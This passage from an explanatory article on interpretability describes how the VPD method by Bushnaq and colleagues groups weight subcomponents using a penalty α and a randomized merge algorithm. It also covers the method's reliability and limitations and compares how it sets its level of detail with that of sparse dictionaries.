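|---|---|---|---|---|---|
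| A, B, C, D | 4 | 900 | 1,200 | 2,800 | **8,800** |
| AB, C, D | 3 | 596 | 911 | **2,591** | 8,891 |
| AB, CD | 2 | 390 | **780** | 2,860 | 10,660 |
| ABCD | 1 | **260** | 1,040 | 5,200 | 20,800 |

The network, the subcomponents and their causal importances are the same in every column, but the number of components ranges from one to four. A full model behaves similarly at the extremes of α. When α is 0, putting everything in a single group incurs no penalty, because log₂1 is 0. When α is very large, subcomponents merge only if they are causally important on exactly the same tokens.

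For two subcomponents that the network needs equally often, Bushnaq and colleagues work out an approximate threshold. If c is the share of one's uses on which the network also needs the other, merging lowers the cost when

α < ½ log₂k × c/(1 − c).

The choice of α determines how much two groups must overlap to merge. With 10,000 groups, a pair that overlaps half the time merges if α is below about 6.6, and one that overlaps 90 per cent of the time merges if α is below about 60.

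In the toy model with 100 functions, the choice of α hardly matters. The 50 output subcomponents always occur together, so they merge at any α above zero, while the functions occur independently and rarely coincide. If causal importances were exactly 0 or 1, any α above about 1.5 would give 101 components. A language model probably has many pairs of subcomponents with intermediate overlap, and α determines how many components those pairs form.

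Comparing every possible grouping would take too long, so the algorithm starts with each subcomponent in its own group and repeatedly merges two groups. It ranks the possible merges by how much each would lower the objective it minimizes, then picks one at random, with a strong preference for those near the top. With the published setting, it takes the best merge about 18 per cent of the time and one of the best five about 63 per cent of the time. The randomness helps it avoid early merges that look good but lead to a poor grouping. It continues until one group remains, and the researchers keep the grouping from the point where further merging started to raise the objective. Because of the random choices, two runs on the same subcomponents may produce different groups.

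### How far the groups can be trusted

Bushnaq and colleagues mostly work with ungrouped subcomponents. They did not tune α carefully, and they warn that their components may not reflect the best grouping.

The similarity between runs was 0.32 for grouped components, against 0.28 for single subcomponents. If the runs differed mainly by dividing the same high-rank mechanisms along different directions, grouping should have raised the score much more, as it would for the rank-50 component. The small rise suggests that this harmless kind of degeneracy is not the main reason for the disagreement. The evidence is weak, though, because a poorly chosen α could have left most of those mechanisms split, or grouped them differently in each run.

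The algorithm also groups subcomponents based only on whether the network needs them at the same position in the text. The parts of an induction circuit operate at different positions, so the algorithm would count the circuit as several components even if the network never uses one part without the others.

Grouping can also wrongly merge subcomponents that the network needs on nearly every token. The two attention subcomponents for recent tokens would merge at almost any reasonable α, which seems right because they work as a pair. But any other subcomponent needed on nearly every token would merge with them just as readily, whatever it does.

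Because VPD groups subcomponents after training rather than during it, it also has to count two subcomponents as needed when they cancel each other out. If they formed a single component with one mask, scaling it would change nothing, and VPD could mark it as unneeded. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the mask test stricter than necessary, and suggest that future methods could form the groups during training. They don't know how much difference it makes in practice.

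### What sets the level of detail

In a sparse dictionary, the width determines how finely the latents divide the model's features, and Leask and colleagues found no width at which the latents were natural units. VPD depends much less on its equivalent setting, the capacity, which Bushnaq and colleagues describe as "not extremely sensitive". They advise choosing a capacity within about a factor of two of the true number of subcomponents.

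That advice assumes there is a true number, but other settings can change that number. The importance penalty affects how many subcomponents count as needed on each token. The frequency penalty affects how readily VPD splits a subcomponent that does several jobs, and α determines how many of the resulting pieces are regrouped. The level of detail may therefore still be a choice, made through the penalties and α instead of the width.

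Changing α at least has a more transparent effect than changing dictionary width. Each group is the exact sum of its subcomponents, so a researcher can move between coarse and fine descriptions without retraining. The latents of a wide dictionary have no such exact relation to those of a narrow one.

Bushnaq and colleagues also propose a decomposition with adjustable resolution. The predictor would estimate how much accuracy a description would lose by leaving out a subcomponent, rather than predict whether the subcomponent is needed. A short description would include only the most influential subcomponents, and a longer one would add the rest in order of influence. Researchers could then choose the level of detail explicitly, but every description would use the same subcomponents, so it would still depend on where that run had divided the weights.
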